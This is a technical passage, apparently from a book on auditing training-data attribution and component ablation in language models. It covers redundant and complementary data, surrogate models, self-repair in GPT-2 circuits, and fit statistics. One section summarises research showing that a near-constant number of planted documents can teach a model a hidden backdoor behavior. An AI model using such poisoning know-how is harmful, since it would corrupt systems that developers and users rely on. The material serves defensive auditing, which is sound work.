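Because comparing scores for individual examples can miss interactions, an auditor has to measure what groups of training examples do together. There are far too many groups to test them all, so it helps to know that interactions are likely among near-duplicates, among facts that a model has to combine, and wherever a behavior depends on a minimum amount of harmful data.

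### Near-duplicates

If two documents teach the same thing, the model learns most of it from either one. Heo and colleagues point out that summed scores then exaggerate the effect of adding both documents and understate the effect of removing both. In the redundancy column of the two-unit table, the effects of adding each unit separately to an empty set sum to 2, while the effects of removing each separately from the full set sum to 0. The actual effect of adding or removing both units together is 1.

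The error can be large even in linear regression. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, express it in terms of leverage, a number h between 0 and 1 that measures how much the model's fit at a data point depends on that point. If the training set contains c copies of an example, removing all of them changes a prediction by

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times as much as removing one. With two or more copies, this ratio is always greater than c. Suppose there are ten copies, each with a leverage of 0.09, and count the effect of removing one as 1. By the same algebra, removing five has an effect of 8.3, and removing all ten has an effect of 91. A developer who deleted half of the copies would see less than a tenth of the effect of deleting them all. The formula starts from the exact effect of removing one copy, so a more accurate estimate of single effects wouldn't help.

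Examples can also be redundant without sharing any text. In the bad-advice experiments, deleting the most influential fifth of the data left most of the misalignment in place.

### Facts that a model has to combine

Complementarity causes the opposite error. If a behavior needs all k sources, removing any one of them ends it, so the leave-one-out effects add up to k times the effect of removing them all together.

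The outcome in this case is the product z₁z₂…zₖ. Its complete expansion has only one term, an interaction of order k. Heidari and colleagues prove that if we average over many questions and each needs its own set of sources, the order of the average is the size of the largest set, whether or not the sets overlap. Interchangeable sources raise the order further, because every alternative counts toward it. This is why the four-source example has an ABCD term even though the dangerous procedure has only two halves.

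At p = 0.5, the best additive surrogate still explains 67% of the variance in such a function when the behavior needs two sources, 43% when it needs three and 27% when it needs four. Adding pair terms would make the fit exact for two sources, but not for three or four.

Complementary documents are also harder to find than duplicates. Each supplies something the others lack, so they may share little text, and a similarity search is unlikely to group them.

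### Thresholds in the amount of harmful data

Some behaviors appear only once the training data contain enough examples of them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents planted to teach a hidden behavior. Whether the behavior appeared depended on the number of planted documents, not their share of the data. Roughly the same number was enough at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. An auditor therefore can't rule out a supplier just because it provided a tiny fraction of the training set.

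Thresholds are difficult for additive scores to capture because a single example changes the outcome only when the total is right at the threshold. Under a rule from Saunshi and colleagues, for example, an outcome occurs if more than half of a set of related examples are present. With an odd number of examples, each one's score is the probability that exactly half of the others are present. The table compares the sum of these scores with the effect of removing the whole set from the full training data.

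| Related examples | Actual effect | Sum of scores at p = 0.9 | Sum of scores at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.24 | 1.9 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.016 | 2.7 |
| 21 | 1 | 0.00014 | 3.7 |

The column for p = 0.9 shows how quickly the proven exponential gap grows with the size of the set. With 21 examples, the sum is too small by a factor of about 7,400. At p = 0.5 the sum is too large, so an auditor who fitted datamodels at both rates would have clear evidence of an interaction. Fitting only at p = 0.9 would make the whole set look harmless.

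### Tensor models

A surrogate with interaction terms could in principle represent all of these cases, but the number of possible terms grows exponentially with the number of units. Heidari and colleagues avoid this by writing the outcome as a short sum of products,

v̂(S) = Σᵣ Πᵢ (αᵣᵢ + βᵣᵢzᵢ),

where each product has one factor for every unit. The four-source function needs four products:

v = 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B) − (1 − C)(1 − D) + (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − C)(1 − D).

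With 24 units, four products have 192 parameters, compared with almost 17 million coefficients in the full expansion. This form works when the interactions follow a few simple patterns, even if each pattern involves many units. A second form, the tensor train, multiplies a chain of small matrices, one for each unit. Both are tensor models because the outcomes of all the subsets form a tensor, a table with one dimension per unit.

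The researchers compared these models with simpler surrogates on the 24-group reasoning task described at the start. They fitted each surrogate to random subsets containing about half of the groups and tested it on 256 new subsets. In the middle columns, always predicting the average would give an error of 1. The last column gives the typical error, in log-probability, when all three groups that supplied one relation were removed from the full data.

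| Surrogate | Error, 512 subsets | Error, 1,024 subsets | Error on joint removals, 1,024 subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| All pairs | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| All pairs and triples | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Selected terms, up to triples | 0.635 | 0.271 | 6.29 |
| Kernel | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| Sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

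Doubling the number of subsets barely improved the linear surrogate, so its error came mostly from leaving out interactions, not from a shortage of data. The tensor models did better with 512 subsets than any other model did with 1,024.

In the fourth row, the surrogate with selected terms had less than half the linear surrogate's error on random subsets but more than twice its error on joint removals. Those removals leave 21 of the 24 groups in place, while the fitting subsets had about 12, so the surrogate was extrapolating. Lower error on random subsets is good evidence that interactions exist, but it doesn't show that the surrogate can predict the effect of the removal a developer is considering.

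The task also favors tensor models. Groups that supplied the same relation contained identical examples, so they were perfectly redundant. One of the tensor train's two orderings relied on knowing which groups supplied which relation, which an auditor would seldom know. The sum of products doesn't depend on ordering, so its results are a better guide to what an auditor could achieve.

The difference was smaller in a more ordinary setting. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on 88 subsets of ten groups of documents about sports and music. On held-out subsets, the linear datamodel had an R-squared of 0.579 and a sum of products had 0.668. These are averages over 15 splits of the same fine-tuned models, and the results varied between splits by about as much as the gap (standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.08). The surrogate with all pairs had an R-squared of 0.565, so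 an auditor who tried only pair terms would have concluded that interactions didn't matter.

### Kernel surrogates

The kernel surrogate in the table works differently. It compares a new subset with every subset already measured. The prediction is

v̂(S) = Σⱼ θⱼ e^(−γh(S, Sⱼ)),

where Sⱼ is a measured subset, θⱼ is a fitted coefficient, h counts the units on which the two subsets differ, and γ controls how quickly a measurement loses relevance. The auditor doesn't have to guess which units interact or how many are involved.

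Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, compared this kernel surrogate with a linear one in several settings, measuring the rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes on sampled subsets. For a small transformer learning modular addition, the correlation rose from 0.18 with the linear surrogate to 0.30 with the kernel, though the second figure varied a lot between runs. For a language model solving coin-flip puzzles, where the units were examples in the prompt and not training data, it rose from 0.43 to 0.54. For ten robot tasks learned together, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.80, because the linear surrogate already did well. Interactions matter more in some settings than in others, and an auditor can't tell how much they matter from the type of model alone.

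How the developer trains the model also affects how well effects add up. In a second arithmetic task, Zhang and colleagues tracked the linear surrogate during training. Its rank correlation eventually fell to 0.01 under ordinary gradient descent as the curvature of the loss grew, but stayed fairly steady under two training methods that limit curvature. An auditor who retrains for fewer steps to reduce costs may therefore find that effects add up better than they do in the deployed model.

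Zhang and colleagues also prove that linear datamodels and influence functions give nearly the same scores when the outcome is close to linear in the weights of the training tasks. In a simple classification problem, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.96. A large disagreement between them could therefore indicate interactions, as in the four-source example, where the influences are all zero and the datamodel scores at p = 0.5 are all 3/8. Disagreement is weaker evidence for a neural network, because influence estimates also differ from retraining for other reasons.

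### Measuring the missing variance without a surrogate

Saunshi and colleagues found a way to estimate how much an additive surrogate would miss without fitting one. The auditor draws a random subset S and then makes a related subset S′ by leaving each unit's status alone with probability ρ and drawing it again otherwise. Averaged over many such pairs, the product of the two outcomes is

E[v(S)v(S′)] = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + …,

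where B₀ is the square of the average outcome, B₁ is the weight of the single-unit terms, and each later coefficient is the weight of the interactions of that order. The auditor measures the average product at a few values of ρ, fits a curve to estimate B₀ and B₁, and subtracts both from the total at ρ = 1. What remains is the weight of all the interactions.

For the four sources at p = 0.5, the coefficients are 81, 36, 22, 4 and 1, each divided by 256. The interactions therefore account for 27/63, or 3/7, of the variance, which agrees with the R-squared of 4/7 found earlier.

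The number of training runs depends on the precision the auditor wants but not on the number of units, so the method is most useful when there are thousands of units. At ρ = 1 the two subsets are identical, so the auditor should train on the same subset twice with different seeds. Squaring the outcome of a single run would count training noise as interaction. The auditor should also divide the estimate by the variance. Saunshi and colleagues instead divide by a total that includes B₀, and report that the resulting share was below 0.1 for almost half of 1,000 test examples. But a large average outcome can make this share small even if the additive surrogate explains little of the variation.

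### Interaction-aware influence functions

All of these checks need many retrained models. When retraining is too expensive, an auditor can add an interaction term to the influence estimate. Heo and colleagues keep the usual estimate of how far the parameters move when a group is removed. This is δ = Σ uᵢ, where uᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ is the contribution of example i. They then approximate the outcome with a curve instead of a straight line:

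estimated effect = ∇f · δ + ½ δᵀH_f δ,

where H_f is the matrix of second derivatives of the outcome. The first part is the ordinary sum of influences. The second part expands into a term uᵢᵀH_f uⱼ for every pair of examples in the group, counting each example with itself.

When the outcome is a loss, the pair term is typically positive if the two examples affect the loss in similar ways. Heo and colleagues show that in two-class logistic regression, similar examples are redundant if they have the same label, and complementary if they have different labels because together they locate the boundary between the classes.

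In the earlier example with 100 values, removing all twenty-five 4s lowers the squared error on a test value of 0 by 1. Summed influences predict a fall of 1.5, and the new term changes this to 0.94. On a test value of 4, the error actually rises by 7, while summed influences predict a rise of 4.5 and the corrected estimate is only 5.06. All of the remaining error comes from δ, which the method still estimates as −0.75 when the mean really moves by −1. The Newton step would correct δ but takes more computation.

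In the retraining tests on groups of similar examples described earlier, the new term raised the rank correlation by up to 0.67.

Heo and colleagues also used the method to choose data for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B from a pool of about 270,000 examples. Their procedure picks one example at a time, using an interaction term to lower the score of any candidate whose effect overlaps with those already chosen. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school math problems, the model answered 19.4% correctly after training on the 5% of examples with the highest summed influence, 46.8% after training on a random 5%, and 52.7% when the interaction term was used to choose the examples. Selection with the interaction term was the best method on five of the seven tests, but on GSM8K two methods that chose text resembling the test problems did better, reaching about 58%.

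The result for summed influence concerns choosing data to add rather than finding data to blame, but it should still worry auditors. A list of the highest-scoring examples can be worse than a random sample because it repeats the same kind of example many times. The top hundred documents may all be versions of one document, so an auditor who reads only those could miss another important source further down the list.

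### Finding the most influential subset

An auditor may instead want the group of at most k examples whose removal changes the behavior most. Hu and colleagues prove that choosing the k examples with the highest scores can fail to find this group in linear regression, even if the auditor knows the exact effect of removing each example on its own.

One reason is the amplification among copies described above, which can make two similar examples with modest effects matter more together than the two that rank highest separately. The other reason is cancellation, where removing two high-ranking examples has less effect than removing one of them. In the four-source example, the Shapley values are equal, so they can't be used to choose which two sources to remove. Removing a random pair ends the behavior only one time in three.

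A natural improvement is to remove the top example, retrain, calculate new scores for the rest, and repeat. Hu and colleagues tested this on a regression problem, a classification problem and a small neural network. At every subset size they tried, the subsets chosen this way were more influential on average than those chosen from a single ranking. For their regression setting, they also prove that this method solves the cancellation problem for pairs if the most influential example belongs to the best pair.

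The search doesn't solve amplification, because it can choose the wrong example at the first step and never go back. With the four sources, all the leave-one-out effects start at zero, so they don't favor starting with A. If the auditor removes A anyway, perhaps because of its Shapley value, B's effect becomes −1 and the next step finds it. But if a third source contained the same material as A and B, removing A would reveal nothing, and the auditor would have to remove a second source without guidance from the new scores.

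### A procedure for auditors

These results suggest checking for interactions in the following order:

1. Cluster similar examples, including copies that appear in different sources, and treat each cluster as one unit.
2. Choose the top candidates and remove them all together, then remove each cluster whole.
3. Remove the candidates in pairs and compare the joint effects with the separate ones.
4. Fit a nonlinear surrogate to random subsets and see whether its held-out error is lower than the linear surrogate's.

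A useful first experiment is to remove all the candidates together, which shows whether the list is long enough. If the behavior persists, something outside the list can still produce it, and the auditor should look for more candidates before studying how the current ones interact. The auditor should also keep each cluster together when deleting examples because, as the ten copies showed, deleting half of a cluster may reveal only a small part of its effect.

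The third step is a two-by-two removal test. For clusters X and Y, the auditor trains with both present, without X, without Y, and without either, leaving the rest of the data unchanged each time. The interaction is

v(both) − v(without X) − v(without Y) + v(without either).

This is the two-unit coefficient c₁₂ measured with all the other data present. If the outcome is higher when the behavior is more frequent, a negative result indicates that the two units are redundant and a positive result that they are complementary. For the four sources, the test gives −1 for the pairs (A, B) and (C, D), and 0 for the other four pairs.

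The auditor can predict the effect of removing a larger group by adding these interactions to the single effects. This correctly gives −1 for A, B and C. For all four sources it gives −2, but the outcome can fall by at most 1, so the auditor still needs to measure large removals directly, even after testing pairs.

Each interaction combines four averages, so its standard error is 2τ/√r, where r is the number of runs per condition and τ is the standard deviation between runs. If τ is 3 percentage points, nine runs per condition give a standard error of 2 points. Testing all ten pairs of five candidates takes 16 conditions, or 144 runs at nine runs each. This may be feasible for fine-tuning but not for pretraining a large model. The auditor should use the margin where possible, so that the outcome scale doesn't create an interaction on its own.

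Pair tests can also miss a threshold. Suppose five suppliers each provide 20 harmful documents, and the behavior appears only when the training data includes at least 60. Removing any one or two suppliers changes nothing, so every pair test gives zero, but removing all five ends the behavior. An auditor who sees both results should try removing three or four at a time.

The surrogate comparison in the fourth step can detect interactions that nobody thought to test, but it needs enough subsets. In one of Heidari and colleagues' experiments, the units were eight groups of examples in a language model's prompt. With 32 measured subsets, the linear surrogate had a normalized error of 1.14 and the tensor train 2.02, so both were worse than predicting the average. With 128 subsets, the linear surrogate's error was 1.27 and the tensor train's was 0.46. An auditor who stopped at 32 would have seen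 no sign of the interactions. If the nonlinear surrogate does no better than the linear one, the auditor should add subsets and compare again before treating the effects as additive.

If it does better, the auditor should also check its predictions for the removals already made in the second and third steps, which weren't in the fitting data. If it predicts these poorly, the auditor should report the measured removals and not use the surrogate to estimate others.

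## Checking for interactions among model components

Removing several components of a trained model together takes far less compute than removing several parts of its training data together, because it requires an ablation rather than a training run. Auditors need joint removals just as much for components, because each component's input includes the outputs of earlier ones. Ablating one component therefore changes what later components compute, and the measured effect includes those changes.

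### Direct effects and self-repair

An attention head can raise a token's logit directly, by writing to the running total that becomes the logits, or indirectly, by supplying information that later components use. An auditor can calculate the direct effect from an unmodified run. Ablating the head removes both contributions and can also change how later components behave.

Rushing and Nanda illustrate the difference with a head whose direct effect on the correct token's logit is 0.5. Ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect, so here it is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Suppose the 0.3 came from a backup head that had been idle. The backup's leave-one-out effect is zero, so the two heads' leave-one-out effects add up to 0.2, but ablating both lowers the logit by 0.5.

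McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern in whole layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B. They gave it factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time. For most prompts and layers, this did less damage than losing the layer's direct effect alone should have done, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. In their examples, ablating an attention layer such as layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this compensation, which was usually only partial, the Hydra effect. Some later layers that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less after the ablation.

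Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in single heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed it. The repair was incomplete on average, but it varied enormously between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relation to the effect of ablation. An auditor therefore can't correct a sum by assuming that the network always makes up a fixed share of a loss, such as 70%.

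Some of the repair comes from the final rescaling and doesn't involve another head or neuron at all. If the rescaling amplifies what remains by a factor g, the logit changes by

(g − 1) × (old logit) + g × (change in direct effect).

If the old logit is 15 and g is 1.02, losing a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by 0.21. A 2% amplification is enough to produce almost all of the repair in the example. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they consider the figure only a rough guide because they had to cap extreme values. The amplification matters less for a margin between two logits. With a margin of 2 instead of a logit of 15, the first term is only 0.04.

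### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-studied case is the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to work out who receives something. For example, after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next name should be Mary. Some early heads detect that John appears twice. S-Inhibition heads then steer the attention of name mover heads away from John, and the name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Researchers mapping the circuit for the first time found its backup heads only by ablating whole groups of heads.

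Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how far the effects in this circuit deviate from additivity. Using 1,000 pairs of prompts, they ablated heads by replacing each one's output with its output on a prompt where no name repeats.

| Heads ablated | Fall in the margin for the right name |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
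| Sum of the two | 6.19 |
| All 144 heads together | 3.68 |

Ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone for 860 of the 1,000 pairs. While the circuit is intact, the other 118 heads push toward the right name. Once the circuit is ablated, they push toward the wrong one, and ablating them too raises the margin by about 1.1. No fixed score for these heads can be correct in both cases.

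Individual heads also change roles when the name movers are removed. The next table shows how much ablating a head lowers the margin, first in the intact model and then without the name movers. A negative number means that ablating the head raises the margin.

| Head (layer.number) | Usual label | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | Backup | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.36 | 0.24 |
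| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | 0.27 |

An auditor who ranked heads by their effects in the intact model would probably ignore 10.2 and report that 11.2 and 10.7 work against the behavior. However, the effects of three other heads with the backup label (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) changed by at most 0.02 when the name movers were removed. The original researchers assigned the label using direct effects and a different type of ablation, so a published label is a poor substitute for repeating the test.

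Components that depend on each other cause the opposite error. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested 36 pairs, each with one S-Inhibition head and one of the early heads that feed it. In all 36, ablating both heads did less damage than the sum of their separate effects, by up to 0.50. Ablating the early head removes useful input to the S-Inhibition head, so ablating the S-Inhibition head as well does less additional damage.

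### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much self-repair is opposition already present in the intact model, rather than a backup that switches on when something breaks. Suppose head C adds 0.5 to a logit, and a later neuron N always writes −0.6 times whatever C writes. N then subtracts 0.3, so the two together contribute 0.2. Ablating C removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.2, as in Rushing and Nanda's example, without any backup switching on.

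Rushing and Nanda had already traced some self-repair to neurons like N. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one late head restored 10% of that head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible vary with the prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten strongest contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of tokens, so an auditor who finds one on a single prompt can't assume it explains self-repair on others.

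Full ablation can't distinguish a standing opposition from a switch, because it tests only one size of disturbance. Ahmad and colleagues vary the size. They take pairs of prompts that contain a true and a false version of the same statement. Let a be a component's activation on the current prompt, a′ its activation on the partner prompt, and m the midpoint between them. Overwriting the activation with the value v gives a dose of

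λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

At a dose of 1, the component is unchanged. At −1, it has its partner's value. At 0, it is midway between those two values and no longer distinguishes the true statement from the false one.

The usual types of ablation also apply doses on this scale, but the auditor doesn't choose them. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, the midpoint is 2. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which reverses the neuron's signal, and +2 on the false one, which doubles it. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 if the neuron's average activation happens to be 2, but pairs with other midpoints get other doses, which can be very large when the two activations are close together.

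Ahmad and colleagues tested four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. In each, they found one or two neurons that accounted for slightly more than half of the margin between "true" and "false". They changed the dose of these core neurons and measured what components further downstream contributed to the right answer. Each contribution roughly followed the line

contribution = own + γλ,

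where "own" is what the component contributes at a dose of 0 and γ is a fixed slope. Of 81 downstream components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. For 52 of them the slope was negative, meaning that they contributed more as the core signal weakened. One neuron in Mistral 7B contributed about −0.76 in the intact model and close to zero when the core neurons had their partner's values. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variation at doses in between, depending on the model.

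This is good evidence for a gradual response over a switch, but weaker evidence for a straight line, since a slightly curved fit predicted the same held-out doses better and the response leveled off past a dose of −1. The share of components with negative slopes may not apply elsewhere, because the study covers one true-or-false task and the researchers chose the components because their weights promote or suppress words about truth. A negative slope doesn't always mean opposition. By the fitted line, one attention component in Mistral contributes +0.22 in the intact model and +0.30 when the core neurons are at the midpoint, which is how a partly active backup would behave. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten later heads that the intervention could reach fit the line, all with negative slopes, and head 10.7 had by far the steepest.

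Even if the dose account is entirely right, additive scores still fail. C and N show why.

| Ablated | Contribution left | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | |
| C | 0 | −0.2 |
| N | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| C and N | 0 | −0.2 |

The separate changes add up to +0.1, but the joint change is −0.2. Although every step in this small network is linear, the effects aren't additive because part of C's effect passes through N, so ablating N also changes how much C matters. The two-unit coefficient is 0.2 − 0.5 − 0 + 0 = −0.3. A negative coefficient indicated redundancy among training examples, but here N opposes C and could never replace it. An auditor should therefore look at the separate effects before calling a component a backup.

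The effects do add up if the auditor holds N at its normal output of −0.3 while ablating C. Ablating C then lowers the total by 0.5 and ablating N raises it by 0.3, which sum to the joint change of −0.2. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026), Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan ran this kind of test on S-Inhibition heads and name movers in GPT-2 small, setting the name mover's output directly so that it couldn't change in response. Changing the S-Inhibition head then altered the name mover's effect by only 2.6% of its typical size in the median run, although the largest deviation within a run was typically 17%. A second test on 24 new prompts met both size limits they had registered in advance. They still call the result exploratory, because numerical noise prevented a comparison with unrelated heads. The result suggests that when ordinary ablations of these heads fail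 to add up, most of the discrepancy comes from later heads changing their output. An auditor could add up effects measured with later components held fixed, but the sum wouldn't predict the effect of an ordinary ablation, in which those components' outputs can change.

### AND-like and OR-like circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda compare redundant heads to an OR gate, which needs only one of its inputs, and heads that depend on each other to an AND gate, which needs all of them. Deleting heads one at a time from an intact run misses the members of an OR gate. Restoring heads one at a time into a corrupted run, in which the model has processed a prompt with a different answer, misses the members of an AND gate.

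Deleting a head and restoring it give very different results in GPT-2 small. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that deleting head 9.9, a name mover, lowered the margin by only 0.29, while restoring it into a corrupted run raised the margin by 2.58. It ranked twelfth of 144 heads by deletion and first by restoration. The nine early heads that detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 by deletion, but restoring any one of them alone had almost no effect.

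How much the deletion and restoration rankings disagree depends on the corrupted prompt. Their correlation was 0.92 when that prompt swapped the two names. It fell to 0.51 when the prompt contained no repeated name, and to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Swapping the names leaves one of them repeated, so the outputs of heads that only detect the repetition change little. With this prompt, all four of the early heads known as induction heads would drop out of the top 26 by deletion, including one that ranks second when no name is repeated. Close agreement between deletion and restoration may therefore mean only that the two prompts are too similar to expose the circuit.

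Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, label a connection between components AND if only deletion finds it, OR if only restoration does, and additive if both do. To check the labels in GPT-2 small, they removed one or two connections into the same component. For AND connections, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR connection did little damage, and for additive connections the second removal added substantially to the damage. The OR connections mostly came from heads with the same function, as expected of redundant connections.

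The method requires deletion and restoration to select about the same number of connections. If one selects many more, the method will mislabel additive connections as AND or OR. A search that deletes connections one by one and keeps only those that turn out to matter will discard the first member of an OR gate and keep the last, so two auditors who search in different orders may attribute the behavior to different heads. Attribution patching, which estimates the effects of deletions from gradients, can miss every member of an OR gate.

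Combining the two directions can still fail when the gates are nested. Suppose A, B, C and D in the four-source example are attention heads, and the harmful answer requires A or B and also C or D. Deleting any one head from the intact run changes nothing, and neither does restoring any one head into a fully corrupted run, because the other half of the requirement is still missing. By Chen and colleagues' rule, none of the four heads would be in the circuit. To see any effect, an auditor has to change at least two heads at once, for example by deleting A and B or restoring A and C.

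### Joint and sequential ablation

Suppose an auditor has ten suspect heads, perhaps from component scores like COAR's. The following tests show whether their scores can be added, and whether the list is missing a backup:

1. Ablate each suspect alone and then all ten together, and compare the sum with the joint effect on each prompt. If they differ, ablate the suspects in pairs to find out where the interaction is.
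2. Keep the suspects ablated and ablate every other component in turn. Any component that matters much more than it did in the intact model is a possible backup.
3. Repeat the main comparisons with smaller ablations and with a different replacement value.
4. Restore the suspects into corrupted runs, singly and in pairs.

A joint effect larger than the sum of the individual effects points to redundancy, or to opposition like that between C and N. A smaller one suggests that the components depend on each other. Comparing the joint effect with the sum on each prompt matters because self-repair is noisy, and errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average. Fitting a more flexible model to single ablations does not replace joint ablations. When Kadu and colleagues fitted cubic curves this way, the typical error in the predicted interaction was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.01 for assuming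 no interaction. They also recommend rerunning the same ablations at a different batch size to measure numerical noise, because real interactions can be very small.

Gong and colleagues look for backup components as in the second test, by measuring how much more an ablation matters once the first set is gone. In the four-head example, ablating A reveals nothing, but with A gone, ablating B stops the harmful answer. The auditor should add any backups to the list and repeat the test until the behavior ends or no new component stands out. With many heads missing, the model may stop answering for unrelated reasons, so each round should also include harmless prompts. For a model with 1,024 heads, one round takes 1,014 ablations. Adding the 1,024 single ablations in the intact model, the 45 pairs and the joint ablation brings the total to 2,084, about twice as many as testing each head once.

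For the third test, the auditor can move each output a quarter, half or three quarters of the way to its replacement. Small ablations make a model look more additive than it is. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that an interaction is limited by the product of the two changes that produce it. If two heads each have an effect of 1 and their interaction is also 1, moving both outputs a tenth of the way gives effects of about 0.1 and an interaction of about 0.01, so the interaction falls from half the size of the summed effects to a twentieth. If a sum predicts the combined effect of small ablations, that is therefore weak evidence that it will do so for full-size ones, and the auditor should always include the full-size ablation.

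If the interaction grows steadily with the size of the ablation, a standing opposition like N's is a plausible explanation. A sudden jump suggests a threshold, so the auditor should avoid extrapolating from smaller ablations. If an interaction appears with zero ablation but not with mean or resample ablation, the auditor can repeat the test with the final rescaling factor frozen at its normal value. If the interaction disappears, it came from the rescaling, and the auditor shouldn't report it as a backup.

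## Reading the fit statistics

Joint removals take extra training runs or ablations, so a developer may instead offer the auditor a single figure for how well a set of scores fits. Four figures are common:

- R-squared, the share of the variance explained, is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.
- Pearson correlation measures how closely predictions and outcomes follow a straight line, whatever the slope of the line.
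- The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between summed attribution scores and the outcomes of retraining on random subsets.
- Precision is the share of the top-ranked units that belong to a group already known to have caused the behavior.

All four statistics depend on the subsets or examples used for the test, and a surrogate can score well and still make large errors on the removal that an audit is about.

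### Testing at another inclusion rate

The two surrogates fitted earlier to the four data sources, at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9, behave very differently when the test rate changes. The slope in the table is that of the line that best predicts the outcomes from the surrogate's predictions, so it should be 1.

| Fitted at | Tested at | R-squared | Correlation | Slope | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
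| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | −2.9 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.01 | 0.76 | 3.8 | 0.50 |

In the second row, about two thirds of the test subsets contain all four sources, and the surrogate predicts an outcome of 1.31 for each of them. R-squared falls to −2.9, even though the typical error is slightly smaller than in the first row, because R-squared divides the squared error by the variance of the outcome. At p = 0.9 the behavior nearly always occurs, so that variance is only 0.02, compared with 0.25 at p = 0.5. A negative R-squared is a good reason not to use the surrogate at that rate, but it is a poor measure of the size of the errors.

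The correlation has the opposite weakness. It is the same for both surrogates at a given test rate, because each surrogate scores the four sources equally. In the last row it is 0.76, although the surrogate predicts slightly worse than a constant does.

Some scores transfer well to interventions of a different size. COAR's correlation, for example, fell only slightly when Shah and colleagues ablated 15% of the filters instead of the 10% used for fitting. But that range is narrow, and a correlation can't reveal a wrong slope. For training data, Saunshi and colleagues think a network probably changes little when its training set grows by 20%, but they note that the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

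Testing only single removals can also favor the wrong surrogate. In the 24-group reasoning task, Heidari and colleagues included a baseline that used only the number of groups present. Its typical error on single-group removals was 0.56, the same as the tensor train's, compared with 1.18 for the linear surrogate. When all three groups that supplied one relation were removed together, the baseline's error was 3.70, compared with 1.40 for the tensor train. Removing one group changes little when two others supply the same examples, so any surrogate that predicts small changes does well on single removals.

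The fit also depends on when in training the outcomes are measured. In a separate experiment, the same researchers trained models on all 256 subsets of eight groups of arithmetic problems and measured the outcomes every two epochs. For problems with five operators, interactions accounted for up to 66% of the variance during training but about 22% at the end. The two halves of the five-operator data were complementary around the time the models learned the task and redundant by the end. An auditor who retrains for fewer steps to save compute could therefore get a worse fit than full training would give, and could even mistake redundant data for complementary data.

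### What LDS measures

Park and colleagues used LDS to evaluate TRAK, and LDS has since become a standard test of attribution methods. To calculate LDS for one prompt, an auditor draws random subsets of a fixed size, retrains the model on each, and records the outcomes. The auditor then adds up the scores of the units in each subset and computes the rank correlation between the sums and the outcomes.

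LDS is a fair test of scores that someone intends to add up, but a poor test of a surrogate that also represents interactions, because the sums discard them. In the four-source example, each source has a Shapley value of 1/4, so every subset of two sources has a sum of 1/2. Four of these six subsets produce the behavior and two don't. As Heidari and colleagues point out, LDS is then undefined even though the Shapley values are exact, because correlation with a constant is undefined. Predictions from the true function would have a rank correlation of 1.

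If the auditor uses all 16 subsets instead, the same scores have an LDS of 0.78. This comes entirely from differences in subset size, since larger subsets are more likely to contain both halves of the procedure. Any four equal positive scores would give the same LDS, so a high LDS on subsets of varying size may show only that the behavior needs enough data.

Heidari and colleagues measured the loss in real training runs with eight data groups. They fitted surrogates to 128 subsets, then tested the surrogates' predictions, followed by sums of their Shapley values, on new subsets of four groups.

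| Surrogate | Rank correlation, direct predictions | Rank correlation, summed scores (LDS) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| All pairs | 0.730 | 0.377 |
| Kernel | 0.738 | 0.386 |
| Tensor train | 0.697 | 0.358 |

The four surrogates have about equally low LDS, but when used directly, three of them rank the outcomes about twice as well as the linear one. A low LDS can therefore result from interactions as well as from bad scores, and the gap between the two columns helps show which is the cause. The experiment included redundancy by design, so the gap will often be smaller elsewhere.

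### Size and rank

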